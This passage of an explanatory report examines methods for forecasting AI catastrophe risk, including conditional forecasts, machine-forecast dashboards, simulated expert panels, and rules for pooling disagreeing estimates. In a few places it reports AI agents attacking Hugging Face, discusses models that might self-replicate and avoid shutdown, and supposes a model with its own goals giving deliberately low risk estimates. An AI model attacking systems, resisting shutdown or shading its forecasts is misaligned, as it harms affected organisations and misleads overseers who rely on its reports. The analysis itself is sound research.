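Here is an invented case. Half of all possible futures are careless, with governments racing each other, and half are careful. Progress is rapid in 80% of the careless futures and 20% of the careful ones. The chance of catastrophe is 8% in a careless future and 2% in a careful one, *whatever* the speed of progress. A forecaster who knows all this should say:

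chance given rapid progress = 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 2% = 6.8%

chance given slow progress = 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.2%

The risk more than doubles between the two forecasts, although speed has no effect on it. Rapid progress is just evidence that people will probably be careless.

The LEAP experts' written reasons suggest that they think faster progress itself raises the risk. Optimists and pessimists agreed that it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. That belief probably explains some of the fivefold difference, but the numbers don't show how much. To find out, an assessor would have to ask directly how the risk would change if, for example, an international agreement slowed AI and everything else stayed the same. People may find that hard to imagine.

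It is also unclear what counts as a catastrophe caused by AI. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two thirds of all risk of a catastrophe this size to AI. Some of those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. On that view, a nuclear war in which both sides used AI to choose targets might count, even if the war would have happened without AI.

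The wording of a conditional question can by itself create an apparent effect. After the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster who answered a follow-up survey put extinction by 2100 at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070, against 0.225% for AI-caused extinction without that assumption. Hadshar reports this as a more than fourfold increase. But the follow-up asked about "human extinction" without specifying AI as the cause, and the superforecasters' median for extinction from *any* cause was already 1%. For experts, the medians given AGI and for any cause were both 6%. If respondents took the question literally, assuming AGI may not have changed their estimates.

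In July 2025 the Institute published a study of language models and biological risk that relied heavily on conditional forecasts. Experts in biology and biosecurity, along with superforecasters, estimated the yearly chance of a deadly epidemic caused by people, and then estimated it again assuming that language models had reached particular levels of skill. The median expert's estimate was several times higher if models could match teams of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of that increase disappeared if model developers and sellers of synthetic DNA also adopted certain safeguards.

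The study shows which developments these experts would find alarming and which safeguards they would trust. This helps in deciding what to monitor. It doesn't measure how many epidemics the models would cause, because a world with such models probably also has better biological tools of other kinds, which could raise the risk too. The forecasts could also understate how much safeguards help, because governments are more likely to require them when they already fear an attack. A randomised trial avoids these problems for the one causal link it tests, so the novice trial deserves more weight than the forecasts on whether models help beginners with laboratory work.

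Researchers can also use conditional forecasts to look for evidence that would settle a dispute. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people with opposed views searched for near-term questions whose answers would change their minds about AI catastrophe. They expected the answer to the best question they found to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

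### Forecasts that events overtook

Many forecasts have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2022, superforecasters' median forecast was that the most expensive AI training run by 2024 would cost $35 million, but a leak in 2023 put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million. In the biological-risk study, most experts thought models would not match virologists at laboratory problem-solving until after 2030, but tests run for the same study indicated that a model already on the market could do so.

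LEAP's members may be making the same mistake. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* noted that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Other forecasts are harder to score. In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert predicted that most of the panel would agree by 2050 that AGI exists, and that September OpenAI declared an "AGI era" when it released GPT-6 Astra. A company's announcement doesn't settle that question. Nor does it settle whether Bostrom will affirm AGI by 2030, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance in 2022 and experts 9%. But forecasters who gave 1% now have reason to doubt their estimate.

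Forecasts of what people will manage to do *with* AI, by contrast, have sometimes been too high, and those for the novice trial were far too high. One trial is weak evidence of a pattern, but an assessor still shouldn't respond to the benchmark record by raising every estimate in a chain from capability to harm. That record justifies earlier dates for capabilities but provides little evidence about the later steps.

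The date of a forecast matters for the same reason. LEAP's ninth wave closed a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so its estimates of 62% and 1% to 5% don't take the attack into account. LEAP can ask the same people the same questions again, which could show how much the attack changed their estimates.

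## Language models as forecasters and simulated experts

The ninth LEAP survey took three weeks. Language models can answer the same questions in an afternoon, and can do so as often as needed. Some researchers now have models search for evidence and make their own forecasts. Others have a model play a panel of experts, each with an invented background, and combine the answers.

### A weekly dashboard of machine forecasts

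In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which produces new forecasts every week. It uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance, with one model per family. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the first four were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

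Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its key sources, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains. The headline figure is the unweighted median of the four answers. The main questions use LEAP's threshold, the death of at least 10% of the world's population:

| Catastrophe | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
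|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | AIRO models, 10 September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| From any cause | AIRO models, 10 September 2026 | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | not given | 4.2% | 10% |

The models' median for AI by 2050 is three times the experts' median, but the models' individual answers ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

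With only four answers, the median is the average of the middle two, so one new model can shift it noticeably. In October, *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) gave the dashboard's figure for AI by 2050 as less than 5%. If Harford read the dashboard correctly, the figure had fallen by more than a percentage point within weeks. A weekly forecast can change because of news, because a newer model has joined the ensemble, or because the same model answers differently on another run. To separate these causes, someone would have to run the old and new ensembles several times on the same day.

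AIRO also covers smaller harms, including epidemics caused by people, cyber incidents and incidents caused by misaligned AI. A harm can reach a threshold through deaths or through equivalent illness or economic damage, for example 100,000 deaths or $220 billion. This is $2.2 million per death, compared with $100,000 in the MIT Delphi study, so the deaths and economic damage in AIRO's threshold are much closer in severity than those in the MIT study's.

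The models make conditional forecasts too. Their median forecast for the best score on the Epoch index in March 2027 was 176. When each model instead assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, the forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to roughly 0.7%. As with LEAP's scenarios, this increase doesn't measure the risk that faster progress would add.

### Are the models good forecasters?

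The Institute trusts the models mainly because of ForecastBench, its own test of forecasting ability. According to Epoch AI, some of the questions come from prediction markets such as Polymarket, and the system generates others from databases on matters such as armed conflict and share prices. Nobody knows the outcomes when the models answer, so the models can't have seen those outcomes in training.

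In October 2025 superforecasters still had a modest lead, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. The best model then had a Brier score of 0.101. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The AIRO project page is a little more cautious, describing the best models as ones that "approach" superforecaster accuracy.

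*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, disputes the claim, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has a stake in the matter. The superforecasters in the comparison answered their questions once, in 2024, while newer models keep answering newer questions. A statistical adjustment accounts for the difference, but it becomes less reliable as the two sets of questions grow less alike. A live contest would avoid this problem. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from Astral Codex Ten, describes one, the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season. That may be too few to separate two groups this close. In an earlier series of quarterly contests, professionals beat the bots from mid-2024 to mid-2025, clearly in three of the four quarters, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

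ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price along with each market question. In a forum post, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 forecasters scored worse than they would have by copying that price. None of the 527 on the leaderboard beat it after he corrected for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median came close but also fell short. So if models match superforecasters on market questions, the reason could be that both stay close to a good price they were given. An AI catastrophe in 2050 has no comparable price, and the nearest substitute is other people's published estimates.

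Even if models forecast well on questions that resolve soon, that skill may not carry over to rare harms. It didn't for the people in the 2022 tournament, and nobody has shown that it does for models. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues more generally that no validated method exists for producing such estimates. The essay accepts that forecasting works well on other subjects, and one of its authors advises LEAP.

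Harford suggests, as a partial answer, that smaller losses are observable and might reveal something about larger ones. AIRO's forecasts of smaller incidents will resolve, and a model that is badly wrong about those should lose credibility on the rest. But accurate forecasts of billion-dollar cyberattacks are little evidence that a model can forecast the death of 800 million people, which would probably come about in a different way.

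### A model playing five experts

Analysts usually ask a human panel to estimate quantities that will never be checked against an outcome, such as the chance that a criminal group with a certain AI model could write working malware. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replace everyone on the panel, including the facilitator, with a language model.

For cybersecurity questions they write five personas: a specialist in defending networks, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each copy of the model receives the same evidence but a different persona, and returns an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons. Another copy, the mediator, then writes an anonymous summary, and the five read it and revise their estimates, as in a human Delphi study. The analyst takes the mean or median of the revised estimates.

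Since nobody knows the true answers to the target questions, Lorenz and Fritz tested the method where the true scores are known, on three published benchmarks that measure how often AI agents complete hacking tasks. They hid one agent's score and had the panel estimate it from the other scores and a description of each agent. With the two leading models they used, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, correlations between estimated and true scores were 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, against 12 to 20 for guessing the mean of the other agents.

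The models' accuracy doesn't seem to come from remembering the scores, because they were off by 13 to 19 points when asked to recall the scores on one benchmark with no other information. But when Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation dropped to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the others, so most of the accuracy came from knowing which AI models are better than others.

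That makes these correlations weaker support than they look:

- The panel had the scores of up to 22 similar agents and only had to place one more among them. On one benchmark, the largest errors came where the hidden agent was better than every agent shown. Risk assessments need that kind of extrapolation most.
- On BountyBench, the correlation of 0.97 for GPT-5.1 mixes three types of task of very different difficulty. Within a single type, the average correlation was about 0.71.
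- The test used one round of estimates, so it says nothing about whether the mediator and the second round help.
- The panellists' ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz also reran three human elicitations. In one, two human panels had estimated how likely an attacker with AI help was to develop malware, and their estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel was within 5 points of one human panel, and the Opus panel was nearly 13 points away from that same panel. In another, on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, both simulated panels gave a median of about 65 millimetres for 2050 under strong warming, compared with the human median of 120.

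### Simulated and human panels on the same attack

The third rerun covered a ransomware scenario from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Murray, Quarks and colleagues had already built their own simulated panel for that paper. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, which required thousands of estimates. They approached 43 human experts, and the nine who accepted covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, which still took 50 estimates per expert in each round.

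To produce estimates at scale, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopt five personas. They used a single round because a second hadn't noticeably improved the estimates. One human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

The simulated panel's estimates of probabilities, such as the chance that a given step of the attack succeeds, were within 6% of the human panel's on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These quantities multiply together, so the errors compound. If a panel's estimates of the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes and the damage per attack are each 50% too low, its estimate of the total damage is one eighth of what it should be. The human panel's estimate of the added risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated panel's.

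The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did. They sometimes predicted less added risk from a more capable AI system, even though the prompt stated that the stronger system could do everything the weaker one could. Murray and colleagues warn that the totals based on simulated experts may be systematically too low.

Adding a correction factor wouldn't solve this, because another model's estimates are off in the other direction. The scenario Lorenz and Fritz used has 10 attackers without AI. With the most capable AI system, the median estimate was 30 attackers from the humans, 27 from GPT-5.1 and 175 from Claude Opus 4.1. The analyst's choice of model can therefore change the total several-fold. (Fritz co-wrote both papers.)

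### Why ten simulated experts are not ten judgements

Averaging helps because different people's errors partly cancel out. Suppose each of n experts has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] ÷ n² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ n

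Adding experts shrinks only the last term. The part ρσ² remains however many there are.

If each expert is typically off by 10 points and their errors are independent, ten experts are off by about 3.2 points and a hundred by 1. With a correlation of 0.8, ten are off by 9.1 points and a hundred by 9.0. Dividing σ² by the variance of the average gives the number of independent experts that the panel is worth:

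effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

| Correlation of errors | 5 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Lorenz and Fritz's results allow a rough guess at the correlation in a simulated panel. In the first round of the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. If these are typical gaps between roughly bell-shaped estimates, the share of the variance that personas on one model have in common is

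1 − (2.4 ÷ 4.8)² = 0.75

Five personas would then be equivalent to 1.25 independent experts, and no number of personas would be equivalent to more than 1.33. These figures are probably too high, because they leave out any errors that both models share. After the mediator's summary, the panel was nearly unanimous, and personas on the same model differed by only 0.5 points, although no new information had been added.

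For example, discussion moved one panellist away from the right answer on a ransomware question. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question was meant to be about the size of a payment when a victim does pay, but four of the five panellists on each model multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The fifth Opus panellist read the question correctly and answered $575,000, but cut its estimate to $275,000 after seeing that it was an outlier.

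Human experts who have read the same reports also make correlated errors, though what they have seen usually varies more. Using different base models helps more than adding personas. AIRO does this, but two of its first four models come from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, so they probably provide less information than four independent forecasters would.

### Counting published opinions twice

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023 gave answers between 0% and 70%.

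Kauk warns against treating the models as independent judges. Doing so would give their average a standard error of 0.3 points, which would make a reported risk of 10% look very precise. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and their answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by later training. An assessor who cites the researchers' survey and then the models as confirmation may therefore be counting the survey twice.

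AIRO's models can also find published estimates when they search the web, including LEAP's. Their figure for 2050 is three times LEAP's, so they aren't simply copying it, but they could be combining it with higher estimates. AIRO records each model's key sources, so a reviewer can check whether a forecast is based on test results and incidents or on other forecasts. Rerunning the models with pages of risk estimates blocked would show how much their forecasts depend on those pages, though the models may still draw on estimates they saw in training.

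The models are also forecasting harm from systems like themselves. Their developers have a commercial interest in the forecasts and control the training that shapes them. A company could train its model to sound calmer about AI without making AI any safer. A model with goals of its own, of the sort Carlsmith worries about, would have a reason to give low estimates. There is no clear sign of either so far. Kauk found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. But differences in training could equally explain that pattern, and it doesn't show that the higher estimates are better informed.

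### What cheap estimates are good for

The reasons for using models anyway are mostly practical. A three-round Delphi study with people typically takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz's rerun of the ransomware study took 11 minutes with either model and cost about $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Opus. Because models don't tire, AIRO can also ask about many thresholds and dates in the same way each week. Its first forecasts came after the Hugging Face attack, which happened too late to be reflected in LEAP's latest estimates.

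Speed matters most for testing what an estimate depends on. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the ransom question and ran it again, and every panellist's first estimate was within 6% of $550,000. When they added recent ice-sheet measurements to the sea-level briefing, the GPT-5.1 panel's medians fell by 11% to 28%, though Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that the size of that drop is right. A human panel would have had to reconvene for each change, and its members would have remembered their earlier answers.

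The ransom error was noticed, however, because the simulated estimates were far below those of a human panel. There is no such comparison for the eight attack scenarios that Murray and colleagues' human panel didn't cover. Assessors who use simulated experts therefore need people to answer at least a sample of the same questions, preferably those about the open-ended quantities on which models disagree most. They can run the simulated panel first, while the questions are still in draft, because a question that a model misreads in an $11 run may well confuse some of the human experts too.

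## Combining estimates that disagree, and showing ignorance

Long discussion doesn't always bring people's estimates closer together. The 22 people in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration spent two months in spring 2023 debating AI risk and looking for near-term questions whose answers would change their minds. At the end, the two camps' median estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150.

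For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose participants because they disagreed. The eleven "sceptics" came from the 2022 persuasion tournament, where each had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and given good reasons. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organisers expected to put the chance above 10%. The search for them began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

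For eight weeks the two camps argued on a private forum. Every two weeks each participant also had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The concerned and sceptical groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, not to anything the sceptics had said.

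Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because in a closing survey each camp listed the other's best arguments fairly accurately. Timing explains part of it. Both camps thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. When the question covered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as the loss of half the population, the median probabilities were 40% for the concerned camp and 30% for the sceptics.

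### Four ways to get one number

Suppose an assessor has to enter a single probability into a model and has only the two starting medians, 25% and 0.1%. The simplest rule is the average:

average = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n = (0.25 + 0.001) ÷ 2 ≈ 12.6%

With only two numbers, the median lies halfway between them, so it is also 12.6%.

The geometric mean of odds first turns each probability into odds, o = p ÷ (1 − p). It then multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root, and turns the result back into a probability:

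pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n) = √(1/3 × 1/999) ≈ 1/54.7, or about 1.8%

Extremising pushes a pooled probability away from 50% by raising its odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, the 1.8% becomes 0.25%.

The study lists every participant's forecast, so the same rules can be applied to all 22 starting forecasts:

| Rule | 25% and 0.1% | All 22 forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 12.6% | 14.4% |
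| Median | 12.6% | 3.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.8% | 0.85% |
| Geometric mean, extremised (a = 1.5) | 0.25% | 0.08% |

The choice of rule for combining the estimates changes the full panel's combined estimate by a factor of up to about 180, which is as large as the disagreement among the estimates.

The average, 12.55%, is the probability someone should assign if they think one of the two camps is right and each is equally likely to be. Averages also add up, so if a panel gives separate probabilities for extinction through misuse and extinction through misaligned AI, the two averages sum to the average of the totals. But the average depends very little on how low the low estimates are. If the sceptics had said one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, it would have fallen only to 12.5%.

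The geometric mean of odds gives low estimates much more influence than the average does, because it treats a tenfold difference between two tiny probabilities as a large disagreement. It also gives the same result whether the estimates are updated on new evidence before or after they are pooled. Suppose both camps accept that a test result is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The geometric mean of odds then gives 5.2% in either order, while the average gives 25% if each camp updates first and 30% if the estimates are pooled first.

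One person's very low estimate can distort a geometric mean, and a single answer of 0% makes the pooled figure 0%, whatever the others think. In the study, two sceptics first gave estimates of about one in a hundred million and one in a billion, one of them through a typing error, and both later moved to one in a million. Replacing only these two estimates with the later ones raises the panel's pooled figure from 0.85% to 1.4%.

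The median is little affected by typing errors and extreme answers, but when a panel splits into two groups it depends heavily on who was invited. No participant gave the 3.5% in the table, which is the midpoint between the highest estimate among the sceptics (3%) and the lowest among the concerned participants (4%). Adding four sceptics at 0.1% would lower the median to 1%, and adding four concerned participants at 25% would raise it to 9.5%.

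Extremising makes sense when forecasters know different things, because the group then has more evidence than any of its members. Tetlock and Mellers' team used it successfully in the IARPA tournament, though it helped less when forecasters had already shared their information. For rare events, it can move the estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose two people both start at 1%, and each then sees a different, independent test result that raises their estimate to 5%. Someone who saw both results should believe about 21%. Extremising their pooled 5% with a = 2 gives 0.3%, because the formula treats 50% as everyone's starting point. An assessor can correct for this by extremising away from the shared starting point instead of 50%, but the concerned and sceptical camps start from different estimates.

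Studies of accuracy can't settle how to combine estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe, because they use questions that resolve within a few years. On those questions, the geometric mean of odds has tended to do better than the plain average, but usually only slightly, since forecasters rarely disagree by a factor of 250.

### Questions that would change people's minds

A pooled figure doesn't show what the two camps would need to learn to agree. To find out, participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions, most of which would resolve by 2030. They turned 33 into questions that people answered in about ten minutes each, and four into questions that people spent about an hour on.

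For each candidate question C, participants gave the chance that the answer would be yes, and their probability of catastrophe (U) if it was. The organisers worked out the probability after a "no" from these answers. They then scored the question by how much its answer would be expected to shift the person's forecast:

value of information = P(C) × D[P(U if C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U if not C), P(U)]

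D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D measures how much better the new forecast q is expected to score than the old forecast p, if q is right. It is zero when the answer leaves the forecast unchanged.

Take someone who puts catastrophe at 20% and sees a 35% chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happens, she would go up to 28%, which implies that she would go down to 15.7% if it doesn't. With logarithms to base 10, the score is

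0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.0045

Being told whether the catastrophe will happen would score 0.217, so the question provides about 2% of the information she lacks. This percentage is typical of the concerned group's better questions.

A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate above 1%, because those cases alone would make their current estimate higher than 0.1%.

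The question that most reduced disagreement between sceptics and concerned participants was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, and this question reduced disagreement the most for 49 of the 121 pairs. The attack on Hugging Face wouldn't by itself count as a yes, because an evaluator has to find all three abilities.

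One pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael, shows how little even this question achieves. Blake put catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. A yes would widen the gap to about 30.3 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. A no would narrow it to 19.2. Blake gave a yes a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the organisers combined, using the geometric mean of odds, into 22.2%:

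0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

The expected gap shrinks by about one point, but only because the combined chance of a yes is lower than Yael's. By her own probabilities, she expects her estimate to stay the same on average.

The most informative question for each camp was whether its own peers would change their minds. If the median estimate among superforecasters from the 2022 tournament rose to 5% by 2030, the median sceptic would raise their own from 0.1% to 1%. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower theirs to 6%, while the sceptics wouldn't change theirs. The median person in either camp wouldn't change their estimate based on whether US economic growth would average 4% a year or whether the government would require testing before release.

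Each camp had eleven people, so much of the ranking is noise. When the organisers resampled the participants, the order of most of the sceptics' questions was close to arbitrary, though the question about superforecasters stayed fairly reliably near the top. The results are best used as a rough guide to which evidence to collect, and they favour testing for dangerous abilities over tracking economic growth.

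### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests that some of the disagreement comes from asking for a probability at all. Lohn argues that probability suits randomness, such as which side of a die will land face up, but that the main problem with AI catastrophe is ignorance, which is more like not knowing what is printed on the sides.

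Lohn's example is a die of which you have seen three sides. One has a star and two are blank. The chance of rolling a star could be described in three ways:

- You know of one star among six sides, so the evidence supports a star to degree 1/6. This is the *belief* in a star.
- You know that two sides are blank, so at most four could have stars. The *plausibility* of a star is 4/6.
- One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so your best guess at the *probability* might be 1/3.

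An expert's view of catastrophe can take the same form, as a triplet of certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. Belief is C, and plausibility is C + I. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

Lohn applies this to the two camps. An expert who says 25% may mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], in which case she claims to know a great deal and gives catastrophe a plausibility of 25%. Or she may mean [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], in which case she has almost no evidence either way and finds catastrophe almost entirely plausible. Lohn turns a triplet into a probability by dividing C by C + N, which gives 25% in both cases. The sceptics' 0.1% could come from [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's 25% from [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. The camps would then see equally strong evidence for catastrophe and differ only over the evidence against it and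 how much is unknown. Lohn doubts that this fully explains their disagreement, because their stated reasons also suggest different levels of belief.

Dividing C by C + N to get a probability leaves out the ignorance. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes is just as defensible, but it turns [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into 50% instead of 25%. So a triplet that is mostly ignorance doesn't correspond to any particular probability.

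### Combining two experts' triplets

Belief functions, the theory behind these triplets, also have their own rules for combining experts. They multiply every part of one triplet by every part of the other. When one expert is certain of catastrophe and the other is ignorant, the product counts towards catastrophe, since ignorance doesn't contradict anything. For experts A and B:

C = C_A × C_B + C_A × I_B + I_A × C_B

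I = I_A × I_B

conflict K = C_A × N_B + N_A × C_B

N works like C. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the other parts by dividing them by 1 − K. Yager's rule adds the conflict to the ignorance. In Lohn's worked cases, A is 15% certain of catastrophe and B is 20% certain, and the cases differ in how the rest is divided:

| What the experts mean | Belief, Dempster | Plausibility, Dempster | Belief, Yager | Plausibility, Yager |
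|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | 32% | 100% | 32% | 100% |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | 4.2% | 4.2% | 3% | 32% |
| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | 7.8% | 58% | 7.6% | 59% |

The same 15% and 20% can therefore produce a belief of 3% or 32%, depending on the strength of the evidence for and against the catastrophe happening. Experts are rarely asked about this, and Lohn recommends that policymakers ask for the strength of the evidence on each side along with the probability. This is good advice even for people who never use the formulas, because it distinguishes an expert who has looked and found little danger from one who hasn't looked.

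The formulas carry more risk. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If ten experts have read the same paper, and each reports 15% certainty and 85% ignorance, the combined belief is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80%. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of each part of the triplets and rescales them to add up to 1. Ten copies of the same opinion then still give 15%. With no ignorance, this is the same as the geometric mean of odds. (Lohn describes its advantage, "external Bayesianity", as giving the same answer whichever experts are combined first. But the plain average passes the test he gives. The term refers to the consistency with new evidence described above.)

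The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out that Dempster's rule also behaves badly when experts strongly disagree. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that the next AI disaster will be a cyberattack and gives 1% to a power-grid failure. Another is 99% sure that it will be an engineered virus, and also gives 1% to a grid failure. Grid failure is the only outcome that neither expert rules out, so Dempster's rule discards the others and produces a combined estimate of 100% for grid failure.

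Yager's rule avoids this by assigning 99.99% to ignorance, which is more honest but not very helpful. Defenders of Dempster's rule blame experts who claim to rule things out completely. If each expert moves one percentage point from their favourite to ignorance, the rule gives 49% to the cyberattack, 49% to the virus and 1.5% to the grid. Multiplying ordinary probabilities produces the same absurd certainty in Zadeh's example, so the problem isn't unique to belief functions. Still, the grid's share fell from 100% to 1.5% after a one-point change, and a result that sensitive isn't a safe basis for policy when experts are as far apart as these two camps.

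### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can represent ignorance without belief functions by putting a probability distribution over the unknown chance. In the die example, the three unseen sides could have zero, one, two or three stars, so the chance of rolling a star is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6. Someone who thinks each unseen side has a one in three chance of a star, independently of the others, would give those values probabilities of 30%, 44%, 22% and 4%. The average chance is then 1/3. The lowest and highest possible values, 1/6 and 4/6, equal Lohn's belief and plausibility.

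The distribution also shows how the answer would change with more information. If the next side turns out to have a star, the average rises from 1/3 to 4/9. Two experts who both say 25% can have very different distributions, one narrow and the other spread from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. A distribution can therefore show the difference that Lohn wants to show with a triplet.

Lohn objects that a distribution imposes a structure that the evidence rarely justifies. Nothing about the die shows that unseen sides have stars one time in three. If we assumed one time in two instead, the average would be 42%. The objection is fair, but somebody who has to bet on the die needs an assumption of this kind, and a distribution states it openly, so others can challenge it. Belief and plausibility avoid the assumption, but they don't settle how to bet. Every disaster that nobody has studied has a plausibility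 of 100%, so a government can't use plausibility to decide which of them to prepare for first. Lohn accepts that experts may be no better at giving belief and plausibility than probabilities. In his view, the purpose is to communicate risk better.

### What to print when experts split

A reviewer should plot the individual estimates before pooling anything, with one dot per expert on a logarithmic scale. A chart of means, such as the one that opens the results on MIT's page about the Delphi study, can't show whether experts agree on a middling figure or have split into camps. If they have split, the review should print the camps side by side with their reasons. For the 2023 study, the entry might look like this:

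| | Concerned (11 people) | Sceptical (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen because | Organisers expected them to say over 10% | They had said under 1% in 2022 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 4% to 65%, median 25% | Under 0.001% to 3%, median 0.1% |
| The same, after eight weeks | Median 20% | Median 0.12% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 32% | Median 1% |
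| Main reasons | More intelligent species have often wiped out others; nobody knows how to align advanced AI | The world usually changes slowly; killing everyone is very hard; the arguments lack real-world evidence |
| Would change most if | Leading alignment researchers became less worried | Other superforecasters became more worried |

The table would be better with a column on the strength of the evidence for and against, as Lohn suggests, but nobody asked these participants how strong they thought the evidence was. Climate reports handle part of this with agreed phrases for confidence, which the table could also include.

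If a decision still needs one number, the review should name the rule and show what the other rules give. For two camps, the most transparent choice is an average with the weight left open:

probability = w × 25% + (1 − w) × 0.1%

The weight w is the reader's confidence that the concerned camp is right. Performance weights could set w if both camps had answered suitable seed questions. The combined estimate is 12.6% at w = 50% and 2.6% at w = 10%. A minister who gives the concerned camp a one in ten chance of being right should therefore plan for a risk about 26 times as high as the sceptics' estimate.

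## Risk models that turn test results and expert estimates into a number

A risk model sets out the chain of events that leads from an AI system to harm and attaches a frequency, a probability or a size to each link. It is meant to show a minister where the danger comes from and which safeguard would reduce it most, neither of which a pooled probability of catastrophe shows.

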